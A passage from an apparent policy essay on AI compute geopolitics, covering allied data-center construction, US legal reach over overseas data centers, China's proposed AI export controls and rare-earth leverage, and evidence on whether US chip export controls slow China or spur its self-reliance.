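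The UAE and the United States ranked as the best places to build data centers. A project takes about 22 months to start operating in the UAE, not counting any delay from the war, and 24 in the United States. An extra year would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The researchers call their conclusions tentative and are less sure of construction times outside the United States. The result still suggests that allies should speed up approvals and grid connections before offering developers cheap power or tax breaks.

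The coalition could work without a treaty or a permanent organization. Its members could speed up security reviews of one another's investments, invest together in critical minerals and agree on common safety tests. The United States could also make it easier for members to buy advanced chips if they met shared standards for data-center security.

Developers would have to give something in return for faster approval. For example, a government might prioritize a data center if its owner used clean energy, paid for new power plants and grid upgrades, or agreed to use less power when the grid was short.

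Of the proposals worked out in practical detail, this one comes closest to the bloc in Davidson's argument. Trump's National Security Strategy puts the American economy at $30 trillion and those of US treaty allies and partners at another $35 trillion, together more than half of the world's output. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and more than China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground relative to authoritarian states, and say they are not asking for faster construction overall.

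Combined electricity totals can mislead just as national ones do. New data centers wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to 10 in the Netherlands, so Europe's share of the electricity may be of little use this decade. The European Union proposed several large AI data centers in early 2025, but construction had not begun on any of them by June 2026. Allies also have reason to doubt American reliability after several years of changing tariffs and chip rules. France is already planning a data center worth more than $30 billion with the UAE.

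### How far American law reaches

A government can claim authority over a data center because it is on that government's territory or because one of the country's companies runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often the United States could claim authority over data centers abroad because American companies run them. They used public information to record who operated each of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

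| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies tend to run the expensive sites, and their share of the investment is about three-quarters when projects with no known operator are excluded. Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operated 48% of the rest, the US government would have some legal claim over about 76% of the total.

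The figure is rough because investment is an imperfect measure of computing power and the search ended in 2024, before the Gulf campuses. The researchers found projects by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign" computing in each country, a method that may have missed ordinary commercial sites. They think they undercounted China's projects.

A legal claim could still help enforce the rule on remote access. Export controls work best before a chip leaves the country, while an American operator could report on customers or refuse them service years later. But the host government also has a claim, and its own police can enforce it. An American court order might stop a company in Abu Dhabi from renting chips to a Chinese customer, but it could not stop the UAE from seizing the building.

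Judging by the same figures, a country may not gain control by hosting a data center. To be independent, it would need its own operators and probably its own models.

### China's controls on technology and materials

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse is one of its aims. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

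China's draft would control the installation of a restricted model on computers abroad, but it would not stop foreigners from using it through a website or an app. China would thus keep control of its models while selling their output. The new American rule, by contrast, treats remote use of a chip much like a sale.

The exemption for public technology is large because many of China's best models are free to download. It makes more sense if Beijing wants other countries to build on Chinese technology than if it wants to keep AI-driven growth at home, since a foreign factory can run these models without paying China anything.

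China can affect American data-center construction more directly through its exports of materials and parts. Since April 2025 it has required export licenses for some rare-earth metals, including yttrium, which manufacturers use in coatings that protect gas-turbine blades from heat. A yttrium shortage could lengthen the five-year wait for a turbine. Transformers are also scarce, and Chinese factories make many of their critical parts. If Beijing restricted exports of those parts, American data centers would open later, but Chinese manufacturers would lose sales.

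### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

China has ample electricity but few AI chips, which is the best evidence that the export controls slow it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips was 1–4% of the American level in 2025 and expect it to be only 1–2% in 2026. Because China has so much spare electricity, it could use additional foreign chips almost immediately.

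Smuggling weakens the controls and shows how much Chinese buyers want the chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. That is nearly half of the 3.3 GW estimated for all of China's AI chips from Epoch AI's and Europe 2031's figures, though the two numbers may not cover the same period or equipment. It is also about 11 times what the licensed chips from the third quarter of 2026 would need. If SemiAnalysis is right, better enforcement could matter more than whether Washington approves another batch of H200s.

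Critics reply that the controls push China to develop substitutes. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for evidence of this in software by counting "forks", the copies programmers make of a shared project in order to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that need less computing power. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules.

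This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that the controls caused the change, and Jin and colleagues themselves describe an association. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rules and gave programmers everywhere a reason to work on language models. Efficient software also saves money for companies with plenty of chips. China had been funding chip self-reliance well before the controls, with more than $150 billion since 2014.

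The effect of US export controls also depends on what they restrict. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, so it probably does speed up Chinese investment, but a ban on selling chip-making machines limits how many chips Huawei can deliver to those customers. The two bans work better together because a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips then has trouble finding domestic ones. Lutnick's argument for selling chips is strongest if the machines remain restricted, but even then each chip sold adds to China's computing power now in exchange for an uncertain loss to its chip industry later.

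The value of a delay depends on when the benefits of AI arrive. If one model decides the contest by 2030, controls that hold China back for three years succeed even if China has an independent chip industry by 2035. If growth stays steady for decades, the same three years matter much less and may not be worth creating a self-sufficient rival. But if growth accelerates as in Davidson's equation, an early delay would leave China further behind every year.
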